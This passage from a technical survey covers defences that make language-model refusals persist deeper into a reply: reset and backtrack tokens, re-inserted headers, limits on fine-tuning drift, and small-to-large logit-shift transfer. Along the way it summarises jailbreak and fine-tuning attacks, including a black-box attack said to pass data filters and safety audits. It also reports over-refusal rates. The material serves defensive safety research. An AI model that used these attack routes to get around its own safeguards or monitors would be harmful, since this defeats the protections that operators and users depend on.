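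With preference training as well, attacks using harmful openings succeeded against Llama 2.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the baseline. Adversarial suffixes succeeded 16.5% of the time, down from 62.5%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues also designed a suffix attack to keep the reset token unlikely at every position, and it succeeded 21.0% of the time. The most successful attack was AutoDAN, which produces long, fluent jailbreak prompts and succeeded 37.0% of the time, down from 84.0%.

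All of this assumes the attacker cannot interfere with the reset token. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can ban the token or keep the text the software was supposed to discard.

### Deleting only the harmful passage

A reset is wasteful when a long, useful answer contains one offensive sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to repair the passage instead. The model writes a backtrack token, copies out the offending words, writes a replace token and gives a safe substitute. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 128,000 question–answer pairs for training, including answers that turn harmful at some point and their corrections.

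The test set had 100 answers that begin helpfully and then turn toxic. Gemma-2-9B continued the harmful text in 52% of cases before BSAFE training and 9% after. A resetting version did so in 45%, which suggests that resets do little about harm that starts late. That comparison is hard to interpret because the paper credits the resetting method to Qi and colleagues in one place and to both groups in another, and Qi and colleagues used no reset token. BSAFE's training data also included the kind of text in the test. On harmful openings for the HEx-PHI instructions, BSAFE cut the attack success rate from 61–77% to 5.0–6.3% across four models.

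The backtrack tokens can also help preserve safety during later fine-tuning. Sel, Li and colleagues train the new model to keep the original BSAFE model's prediction wherever the original gives these tokens more than 1% probability. Elsewhere, the new model learns freely from the new data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, harmful openings succeeded 7.7% of the time on HEx-PHI, compared with 80.3% for a method that restricted only the first few tokens.

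Training on BSAFE's data made ordinary answers worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) found that a judge model preferred a standard model to a BSAFE-trained one 71.8% of the time. They instead inserted harmful passages into good answers from the model they were training, so the original answer showed how to continue after a deletion. This brought the win rate close to even. They also dropped the copying step. The model now writes a token for the type of violation and another that means "delete the last X tokens", a program outside the model deletes them, and the model carries on.

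Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes whole replies, and a critic model looks for violations and determines the reward:

| What happens in the reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| No violation and no deletion | +1 |
| A violation and no deletion | −1 |
| The model deletes a violation and continues safely and usefully | +1 |
| The model deletes a violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
| The model deletes harmless text | −0.5 |

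Unlike the preference pairs for resetting, this scheme penalises every false alarm. Suppose a passage is harmful with probability q and the model always writes a good continuation after deleting it. The average reward is then q − 0.5(1 − q) for deleting the passage and (1 − q) − q for leaving it, so deleting is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%.

On harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, attacks succeeded 24–28% of the time against the standard models, 14–17% after supervised backtracking training, and 1–2% after further reinforcement learning. When testers inserted harmful text in the middle of a reply, the rate was 68–81% for the standard models and 3–7% after supervised training, with or without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore helped most when the model wrote the harmful text itself. This fits the method, which is on-policy,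 meaning that the model trains on its own output.

The reported gains against adversarial suffixes are less certain. The baseline rates are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the paper's other experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3, so the comparison may be between different models.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues also blocked the backtracking tokens in a finished model, and its attack success rate on LMSYS rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the standard model. Most of the protection therefore came from the model's ability to delete harmful text rather than from being less likely to write it.

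### Putting the start of the reply in the middle

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) interrupts harmful replies without changing the model's weights. In a chat model's input, a fixed marker called the assistant header separates the user's request from the reply. Refusals in safety training come directly after this header, so a shallowly aligned model is most likely to refuse there. The method inserts the header again partway through the reply. Every 100 tokens, for example, the software copies the current state, adds the header to the copy and generates up to 20 tokens from it. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it and stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

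The researchers tested re-inserting the header on Gemma-2-9b-it after supplying 500 tokens of a harmful AdvBench answer. The unmodified model refused 0.4% of the time without the re-inserted header and 90.8% of the time with it. A recovery-trained version refused 58.1% of the time without it. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. Re-inserting the header raised its refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

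A second version generates no extra text. A linear classifier takes the hidden state (the model's internal numbers) at the inserted header and labels the reply harmful or harmless. This caught 100% of the same AdvBench cases and takes about 25 milliseconds per check. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless data, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate with 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%, whereas the classifier still caught over 99% after 1,000 steps.

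Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that models have an innate sense of harmfulness that the header unlocks. The text-generating version is better evidence for this than the classifier, because it involves no new training. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled conversations, so its accuracy shows that the hidden state contains information about harmfulness, but not that the model would act on it.

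In the same study, recovery training did not increase Gemma's over-refusal on XSTest, where the trained model refused 12.8% of harmless requests and the original refused 14.0%. The researchers report that over-refusal did increase on Llama-2. The hidden-state classifier wrongly flagged 0.4%.

This method changes no weights, so it produces no log-ratio to transfer, but it could make a shallow transfer more useful. Suppose a large model is writing under a logit shift and the software re-inserts the header for the large model and both small ones. The small models would then be back at the position where shallow alignment changes predictions most, and the shift might produce a refusal late in the reply. This is an untested conjecture based on how the two methods work.

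### What a log-ratio could carry

None of these studies tried to pass resetting from a small model to a large one. The argument here is therefore an inference, and its probabilities are illustrative. Suppose that after a harmful fragment, the aligned small model gives the reset token a probability of 0.9. Its reference model gives it r, and the large model gives it L. A logit shift multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the small models' ratio and rescales the results to sum to 1, as Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, set out. If alignment reduced all other tokens by the same factor, then for small r and L:

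odds of a reset ≈ (0.9 / 0.1) × (L / r)

The same formula applies to "I", the first word of an ordinary refusal.

| Next token | Reference model, r | Large model, L | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset token | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹³ | 0.09% |
| Reset token | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 47% |
| Reset token | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.9% |
| "I" | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 82% |
| "I" | 0.001 | 0.002 | 95% |

The aligned small model gives the reset token the same probability in every row, yet the reset happens almost always or almost never depending on L / r. Pretraining does little to determine L or r for a token that is absent from the data. Training lowers a wrong token's score by less and less as the token's probability falls, so whether that probability ends up at 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹² is largely chance. "I" is common in both models' training data, so their probabilities for it reflect that data and are more likely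 to be of similar size.

Ordinary words can fail too. If the large model assigns a much higher probability than the small one to the harmful sentence continuing, it might assign "I" a probability of only 0.00001, and the shifted probability would be about 8%. But that would reflect a real difference between the models' predictions, which a developer could measure and perhaps offset with a stronger shift.

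Changing the reference model doesn't solve the reset token's problem. If the reference has already learned to reset and gives the token a probability of 0.5, the ratio is a well-determined 1.8, but multiplying the large model's probability of 10⁻¹⁰ by 1.8 still leaves it near zero. Using the log-ratio as a reward for the large model's own outputs wouldn't help either, because the model would almost never write the token and so would almost never be rewarded for it. The large model would first need some training on the token itself.

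The large model also needs a place for the reset token in its vocabulary. Llama and Gemma models have unused tokens that a developer can repurpose. But if the large model came from a different family than the small one, the developer would have to translate between their vocabularies, and the reset token has no natural counterpart in the large model's. Even if the large model produced the token, it would not have learned what should follow. The serving software would also have to recognise the token and discard the earlier text, or the user would see the harmful passage followed by a stray symbol. The blocking experiment gives a rough idea of the effect of losing such tokens.

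Another way to transfer special-token behaviour between models is to copy weight changes. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to predict a "red flag" token wherever a reply is harmful, while leaving the rest of the text nearly unchanged. The provider monitors the token's probability and can block the reply when that probability passes a threshold, which was as low as 0.1% for two of the three models. They saved the weight changes that produce this behaviour separately and added them to copies of the same Llama model that had undergone harmful fine-tuning. This restored much of the protection, but the changes fit only models with the same architecture, so a larger model cannot use them directly.

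A provider could use the aligned small model as a monitor instead of relying on the transfer. Under a logit shift, the small model already processes everything the large model writes, so software could track the probability it assigns to a reset or red-flag token and stop the reply when that probability rises. The large model's own alignment would not change.

A small model that recovers in ordinary words, without a special token, looks like the better starting point for transfer through the log-ratio. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, trains on replies that break off just before the first clearly risky token and continue with a sentence like "I should stop here". *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses no special token, despite its name. It trains reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. During training, a second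 model marks where the reasoning turns unsafe. The reasoning model then restarts repeatedly from that point and earns a reward when its final answer is safe.

On jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak set, Qwen3-8B answered safely 56.0% of the time before training and 95.1% after. Similar training from fixed unsafe openings reached 80.2%, slightly less than plain reinforcement learning at 82.8%. Models still recover poorly when the harm is well disguised. In a test where unsafe reasoning builds up gradually from innocent steps, two other models trained this way answered safely only 23.5% and 37% of the time.

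Indirect evidence suggests that a logit shift can pass this kind of self-correction from a small model to a large one. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide a 32-billion-parameter model that rarely corrected itself. Under the shift, the large model often wrote words it already knew, such as "Wait", and revised its work. Its accuracy on hard competition mathematics rose from 44.7% to 55.3%. However, the tasks tested reasoning rather than refusal, and the researchers measured self-correction by counting keywords.

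## Limiting how far fine-tuning can move the first tokens

Recovery examples and reset tokens extend safety further into a reply. Another strategy leaves refusals dependent on the opening tokens and tries to stop later fine-tuning from changing those tokens. Customers often do this fine-tuning. They can train many hosted models on their own data, and may remove the refusals by accident or on purpose.

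### Why a few training steps undo a refusal

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

An aligned model gives the first word of a harmful answer almost no probability, but it predicts the later words better. The gradients from harmful fine-tuning are therefore largest at the start of the answer, which is the part a shallowly aligned model's refusals depend on.

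Harmless data can have a similar effect. A chat model gives a high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a dataset of database queries start directly with the query. The model therefore gives the correct first token a low probability, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the large correction during training also disrupts its refusals. The speed of the change is consistent with this explanation. When they trained on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate reached 22.1% within ten updates, and several hundred more added only a few points.

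Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for how much each token matters. For small changes, the change in a model's rate of safe replies is a sum over all partial replies and all possible next tokens:

change in safety ≈ Σ p(partial reply) × P(safe ending | partial reply, next token) × change in p(next token | partial reply)

A change in how the model behaves deep inside a harmful answer affects safety only in proportion to how often the model reaches that point. If a model opens harmfully once in a thousand tries, losing every refusal after the opening reduces safety by at most 0.1 percentage points, while losing the refusal at the first token can eliminate nearly all of it. In a harmful-opening test, the tester supplies the partial reply, so later changes have their full effect on the result.

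### A separate limit for each position

Qi and colleagues replaced the usual fine-tuning loss with one that limits drift at each position t:

minimise over p: E[ −Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log( p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁) / p_aligned(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t₋₁) ) ) ]

Here p_aligned is the model before this fine-tuning, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β_t sets the strength of the limit. The inner logarithm is a log-ratio like the earlier ones, but it measures change from the aligned model.

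Let Δ be log p_aligned − log p, which is negative when fine-tuning has made the token more likely. As β_t approaches zero, the loss at that position becomes the ordinary loss, −log p, plus a constant. As β_t grows, the loss approaches 2 · max(Δ, 0). This limit is zero once the token is at least as likely as it was in the aligned model, so raising its probability further does not reduce the loss.

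For values in between, the gradient shows what happens. It is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by a weight:

w = 2σ(β_t Δ)

At the start of training, Δ is 0 and the weight is 1. Suppose a token's log-probability then rises by 2, which makes the token about 7.4 times as likely. Then Δ is −2, and the weight is 0.90 at β = 0.1, 0.54 at β = 0.5 and 0.04 at β = 2.

The limit applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its original one, so it is strictest on tokens to which the aligned model gave very low probability. For "Sure" to go from 0.01% to 50% after a harmful request, its log-probability must rise by 8.5, and at β = 0.5 the weight falls to about 0.03 by then. For a word that goes from 30% to 90%, the weight is still 0.73. However, the loss only weakens the upward push on a token that has already risen and never pushes it back down.

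Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Because every weight starts at 1, the first updates are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning and could break the refusals before the limit takes effect. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates.

### What the limit protected

The table gives attack success rates (%) on plain harmful requests after fine-tuning. The identity-shifting data teaches the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient.

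| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, limited | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 8.1 | 83.6 | 9.1 |
| Backdoor, with the secret phrase | 90.9 | 10.9 | 82.3 | 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

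With the limit, the models could still learn most of what they would otherwise have learned from the harmless data. The largest drop in performance was on GSM8K, where Llama-2 reached 37.4% accuracy with the limit and 41.7% without it, up from 25.5% before training. The limit did not reduce Gemma's performance.

The limit has to be stronger on the first tokens than on later ones. With β = 0.1 at every position, the harmful examples still succeeded 86.2% of the time. Raising β to 2 at every position cut that to 0.5%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%.

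The comparison on harmless data overstates the benefit of the limit, because the ordinary runs in the table did not have the gradual start. When Qi and colleagues added the gradual start to ordinary fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 3.8% after dialogue summaries and 3.3% after database queries, almost as low as with the limit, and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 41.6%. The gradual start therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement on harmless data. It did not help against the harmful examples, where attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time, so the limit is clearly needed there. The limit also depends on the gradual start. With the limit but no gradual start, attacks succeeded 29.1% of the time after the harmful examples and 69.6% after identity shifting.

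Qi and colleagues also applied the limit to their recovery-trained model. This helped against identity shifting (a rate of 3.0%), but the rates for harmful examples (5.2%) and the backdoor (12.7%) were slightly worse than for the ordinary chat model. In all these tests the model generated its own opening, and nothing in the method would help a model recover from a harmful opening.

### Tests on newer models

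Two groups have since tested the limit as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on 4,500 GSM8K problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. They measured attack success, as a percentage, on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HarmBench.

| Model | Fine-tuning | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | GSM8K accuracy |
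|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 71.3 | 94.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Limit on early tokens | 10.9 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Limit on safety tokens | 9.3 | 29.5 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 81.5 | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Limit on early tokens | 61.3 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Limit on safety tokens | 1.0 | 0.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary | 89.5 | 86.0 | 75.7 |
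| Gemma-2-9B | Limit on early tokens | 26.5 | 42.5 | 78.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Limit on safety tokens | 12.1 | 14.5 | 79.8 |

On Qwen, the limit on early tokens blocked the learning the customer wanted (the model's accuracy was already 56.6% before fine-tuning), and most HarmBench attacks still worked. On Llama-3.1, it barely protected the model. Longer training may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues' settings imply about 7,500 updates, while Qi and colleagues' run on 100 harmful examples needed no more than 50. The weight w gets small but never reaches zero, so enough updates can still gradually weaken a refusal.

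Wang and colleagues' own method, the better-performing alternative in the table, limits how far fine-tuning can shift the probabilities of about 50 "safety tokens" at every position. They choose these tokens by comparing an aligned model with its base model on refusals and picking the ones whose probability rose most, such as "I" and "cannot". They train the new model to match the aligned model's relative probabilities among those tokens.

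At first this worked only moderately, because the aligned model used as the reference is itself shallowly aligned. When the training text is a harmful answer, the model's preference for refusal words weakens once it is given the request and the harmful text so far. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in the predictions it makes when given the reply without the request. In a test with news classification as the harmless task, this cut HarmBench attack success from 51.5% to 10.5%.

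In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that the limit on early tokens gave stronger protection. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks with 10% harmful data. With the limit, a classifier judged an average of 25.1% of replies to harmful requests to be harmful, compared with 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With a backdoor, the rates were 16.9% and 65.7%. As the harmful share of the data grew from 5% to 30%, the rate of harmful replies under the limit rose from 21.5% to 33.3%. Accuracy on two classification tasks fell by about 1.5 points, and the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 43.9% to 33.6%.

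Their own method keeps the model's hidden state at the end of each of a few harmful requests close to what it was before fine-tuning. The model predicts the first token of its reply from that hidden state, so this method protects the opening even more narrowly than the limit on five tokens. It reached 5.7% with no loss of average task performance, and on one task a single request was enough to bring the rate down to about 6%. These results suggest that protecting the opening is reasonable and that the weakness is in how the token-wise loss does it.

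Another option is to remove the harmful data and leave the loss unchanged. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether each training example would make the model less likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I" and more likely to begin with "Sure", then drops the worst examples. On a mix of 100 harmful examples and 1,000 dialogue summaries, ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success to 96–99% on four models, while filtering kept it at 1% or less. The paper assumes that the provider can measure safety reliably, and it does not address backdoors.

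*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that fine-tuning attacks with harmless-looking data usually target the first several tokens, so having an aligned model write those tokens blocks these attacks, but attacks that target later tokens can still succeed. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports an attack that got past data filters, defensive fine-tuning and safety audits, with a success rate over 96% on OpenAI's GPT-4 series.

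### Putting the decision early on purpose

If the opening determines the rest of the reply, a developer can train the model to open with a judgment about the request instead of "I cannot". In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a line about the user's intent, then a line with the decision COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply. They designed this for attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

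Training uses reinforcement learning on conversations known to be harmful or benign. The reward is 1 if the model's last turn contains the correct label followed by a reply, and 0 otherwise, so no judge model is needed. A second version uses a judge and allows a third label, for steering the user towards something safe. The version without a judge raised the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking for the two lines in a prompt, without training, gave 66.3% and 71.8%, respectively.

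The decision line matters most. In the version with a judge, removing it lowered safety on every set of attacks, and on human-written attacks the model did worse than the original Llama. Removing the line about intent did much less harm. Ma and colleagues also overwrote the decision with REFUSE or COMPLY. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained models completely safe, much as supplying "I apologize, but I cannot" had done for Llama-2's base model. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones stayed much safer, so training had also changed how they reply.

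The argument for this design is that a rule can check the decision, so training takes few resources and monitoring is easy. The design also blocks one of the usual ways around shallow alignment, since the trained models almost never switched to COMPLY when the researchers sampled repeatedly with varied settings. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) similarly treats shallow alignment as something both defenders and attackers can exploit.

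The protection weakens when someone inserts harmful text after the model's decision to refuse. Ma and colleagues tested this by forcing a REFUSE and then supplying the first tokens of a harmful reply. A handful of tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama held up well at first and declined gradually, but the trained Qwen3 was little better than the untrained one once the harmful text got longer. The researchers say their threat model excludes such attackers because it assumes users control only their own messages, so the design offers little protection for a model with public weights.

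The design also increases over-refusal. On XSB, a test of exaggerated refusals, the rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which seems to understate it. Fine-tuning could also weaken the design. A customer's data would normally contain replies with no decision line, so training on it would make the model less likely to start with one, just as training on database queries makes it less likely to start with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". A developer would probably want to combine the design with one of the guards above.

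### What the limit would do during transfer

The consequences for transfer are inferred from how these methods work, not from experimental results. The limit preserves a model's own refusals, so it has nothing to preserve in an unaligned large model. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method also anchors existing safety and cannot create it.

The limit would work against the transfer if it were applied while an unaligned large model learns from a small model's reward. Suppose the large model gives "I" a probability of 1% after a harmful request and needs to reach 90%, a rise of 4.5 in log-probability. If the same weights applied, the push toward "I" would shrink over that rise to 0.19 of its normal size at β = 0.5 and to 0.0002 at β = 2. At β = 0.1, the setting for later positions, it would still be 0.78. Training would therefore hold back the opening refusal and leave the later tokens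 free to change. Qi and colleagues derive their loss from a reward objective with a separate penalty on drift at each position, so reward training could include the same kind of limit directly.

Limiting changes to the first tokens while transferring deep alignment from a small model might be useful if the large model already refuses at the opening. The limit would protect those refusals while the large model learned from the small one how to recover at later positions. The training texts would still have to include replies that had already turned harmful. If the large model is unaligned, it makes sense to transfer the alignment first and apply the limit in any later fine-tuning, with the newly aligned large model as p_aligned.

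A decision line like Ma and colleagues' might be easier to transfer than a recovery. It uses ordinary words, a prompt is enough to make an instruction-tuned model write it, and the log-ratio has to be higher for the right label at only one point. But they found that the KL divergence between their trained and untrained models peaks around the decision and then fades. A large model given this log-ratio would make a better decision but get little help if its reply turned harmful afterwards.

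## Adding a small model's log-ratio to a large model's predictions

Limits on fine-tuning can only preserve refusals that a model already has. If a large model has none, a developer can transfer them from a small model by adding the small model's log-ratio to the large model's logits during generation, without changing the large model's weights. Two groups developed this logit shift at about the same time. Mitchell and colleagues called it emulated fine-tuning, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) called it proxy tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Both use the same equation, which goes back to DExperts, a 2021 method for making generated text less toxic.

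### One large model and two small ones

Three models run at every token: the large model, the aligned small model and the small model's reference. Each gets the request and the reply so far, and scores every token v in the vocabulary. A program then combines the scores:

new score(v) = large score(v) + α · ( aligned small score(v) − reference small score(v) )

All three models then continue from the token the program picks. The term in brackets is the token's log-ratio plus a constant, which softmax removes because it is the same for every token. The number α sets the strength of the shift, and both groups used α = 1 in their main experiments.

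In theory, the log-ratio should reweight whole replies, but that would require summing over every possible reply, so Mitchell and colleagues approximate it by rescaling the probabilities at each token. *From r to Q* (2024) partly justifies this by treating a token's log-ratio as an advantage, meaning how much choosing that token raises the expected reward from that point on. But the log-ratio comes from the small models, so it reflects how a small model would finish the reply, and the large model may finish it differently.

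Running the extra models slows generation. When Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another, generation took about 2.4 times as long as with a directly aligned 13-billion-parameter model, and about 1.5 times as long as with a directly aligned 70-billion-parameter model. Running them in parallel on separate processors removed most of the delay. Mitchell and colleagues used speculative decoding, in which the aligned small model drafts several tokens, the other two models check them all at once, and the program keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check. This made generation up to about 2.5 times faster without changing the output, because the aligned small model and the combined system differ strongly at only a few tokens.

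Adding scores token by token requires all three models to share a vocabulary, though they need not belong to the same family. Two groups have worked around this requirement. In their work on reasoning, Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the one with the closest spelling in the other vocabulary, and a small Qwen-based model then improved the mathematical performance of large models from three other families. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) convert each model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte, roughly the next character, by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that continue with that byte. When they used the log-ratio from a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, although the aligned small model scored only 51.9% by itself.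 Neither group tested refusals.

The method also needs access to the large model's scores. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that many methods that intervene during generation have a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues could steer GPT-3.5 only on multiple-choice questions, because its interface returned just the five most likely tokens and always started a new reply instead of continuing a partial one. An interface that stops users from supplying a harmful opening therefore also stops them from applying a logit shift to long replies, though the provider can still apply one.

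### What the first experiments measured

Mitchell and colleagues tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on 256 requests from a dialogue dataset and 256 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. A large base model with a small model's log-ratio achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a directly aligned large model has over the small one. The gain in helpfulness was smaller. Pairing a small base model with a large model's log-ratio improved helpfulness more than accuracy. The large model thus seems to keep its knowledge when the small model's log-ratio is added, while its manner of answering depends more on the model that supplies the log-ratio.

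The harmlessness experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained to be helpful and the other to be harmless, and blended their log-ratios in different proportions. As the proportions changed, the replies shifted smoothly between helpfulness and harmlessness. Applying the blend to a 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off between the two than applying it to the 7-billion-parameter one. The requests came from the same dialogue dataset, and the models wrote their replies from the beginning.

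Liu and colleagues used the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model to steer larger Llama 2 base models. The table shows their results at 70 billion parameters, in percent. AlpacaFarm is a set of open-ended instructions, and TruthfulQA contains misleading questions.

| Test | Small aligned model | Large base model | Large base model with shift | Large model aligned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
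| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| ToxiGen, toxic replies | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ToxiGen comes closest to testing a harmful opening. Each prompt lists hateful statements about a group of people and asks the model to continue. The large base model usually continues the list with another hateful statement, and the shift stopped this completely. However, the statements were part of the user's request, and the aligned small model received them in its chat format, with a marker showing where the request ended. The small model was therefore starting a new reply, where even a shallowly aligned model refuses. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the steered 13-billion-parameter model begins with "I cannot agree with or promote such harmful and discriminatory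 beliefs".

Neither paper gave the model the start of a harmful reply to continue. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) later tested this directly, using a related way of mixing two models.

Liu and colleagues recorded where in a reply the shift changed the large model's most likely token. On every dataset they plotted, this happened most often at the earliest positions. We would expect this from the KL curve, because the aligned small model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, in which Qi and colleagues had found shallow alignment. However, the plots cover everything that chat training changes and do not isolate refusals.

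The shift can also act late in a reply if the small model has learned a behavior that belongs there. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on GSM8K solutions, which end with four hash signs followed by the answer. When they added its log-ratio to the predictions of large base models, those models used this ending in more than 99.7% of their replies, although they had not been trained on the format. This is encouraging for deep refusals, but it is a much easier case because nothing earlier in a solution makes the hash signs less likely, whereas a harmful opening makes the large model less likely to refuse.

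### The odds, worked through

The effect of that push is easiest to see with two possible continuations, "refuse" and "go on", and made-up probabilities. The odds of refusing are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of going on. With only two options, the formula for the shift becomes:

new odds = large model's odds × ( aligned small model's odds / reference small model's odds )^α

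Suppose alignment raised the small model's probability of refusing at the start of a response from 0.05 to 0.95. This multiplied its odds of refusing by 361, from 0.053 to 19. The large base model refuses with probability 0.02, or odds of 0.0204. Multiplying these odds by 361 gives 7.4, which is a refusal probability of 7.4 / 8.4, or about 0.88.

Now suppose the reply already contains twenty harmful tokens, and the large model's refusal probability has fallen to 0.001. Shallow safety training will have barely changed the small model's predictions at this position, while deep safety training will have changed them a great deal.

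| Position and small model | Small model's refusal probability, before and after alignment | Odds multiplied by | Large model alone | With shift, α = 1 | With shift, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, either small model | 0.05 → 0.95 | 361 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.9996 |
| Twenty harmful tokens, shallow | 0.02 → 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 |
| Twenty harmful tokens, deep | 0.02 → 0.90 | 441 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

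The two small models would look equally good if tested only with ordinary requests, since both make the large model refuse 88% of the time at the start of its response. After twenty harmful tokens, adding the shallow model's log-ratio barely changes the large model's refusal rate. The log-ratio makes the large model's refusals last beyond the first tokens only if the small model's own refusals do.

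As with the reset token, the result depends on the large model's original predictions. The deep small model refuses with probability 0.90, but adding its log-ratio to the large model gives a refusal probability of only 0.31. A developer therefore cannot determine how safe the combined system will be by testing only the small model on harmful openings.

### Choosing the strength

A large model that is more committed to the harmful answer needs a stronger shift. If its refusal probability were 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the deep small model would raise it to only 0.4% at α = 1 and to 66% at α = 2. The strength needed for an even chance of refusing is:

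α = log( large model's odds of going on ) / log( factor by which alignment raised the small model's odds )

For the deep small model, this strength is 1.1 when the large model starts at 0.001 and 1.9 when it starts at 0.00001. For the shallow one, it is about 17 even when the large model starts at 0.001. A strength that high would ruin the text, since any quirk of training that doubled a token's odds in the small model would multiply them by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, in the large one.

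*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives loose support for this arithmetic. It added a stronger model's scores, multiplied by a number H, to those of weaker models on school mathematics. One S-shaped curve, in which H and the weaker model's training compute add together, fitted accuracy to within 1.7 percentage points on average. Models with less training compute therefore needed a higher H to reach the same accuracy, much as a more committed model needs a higher α. But the paper added the stronger model's full scores, without subtracting a reference model's, and measured whole answers instead of single tokens.

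A stronger shift also carries over more of the small model's errors. Suppose alignment raised the small model's probability of refusing a harmless request from 1% to 10%, and the large model starts at 1%. The large model then refuses 10% of the time at α = 1, the same as the aligned small model, and 55% of the time at α = 2.

Experiments show a similar drawback. When Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, answers became steadily more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that a strong shift makes the model more likely to decline to answer. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) used small models to guide larger ones on questions about images. Values of α between 0.1 and 1.0 generally helped, but as α approached 1.5, accuracy fell towards that of the small model. Even at 0.5, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on spatial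 relations dropped from 80.0% to 77.2% when it was guided by a 2-billion-parameter model that scored 67.7%.

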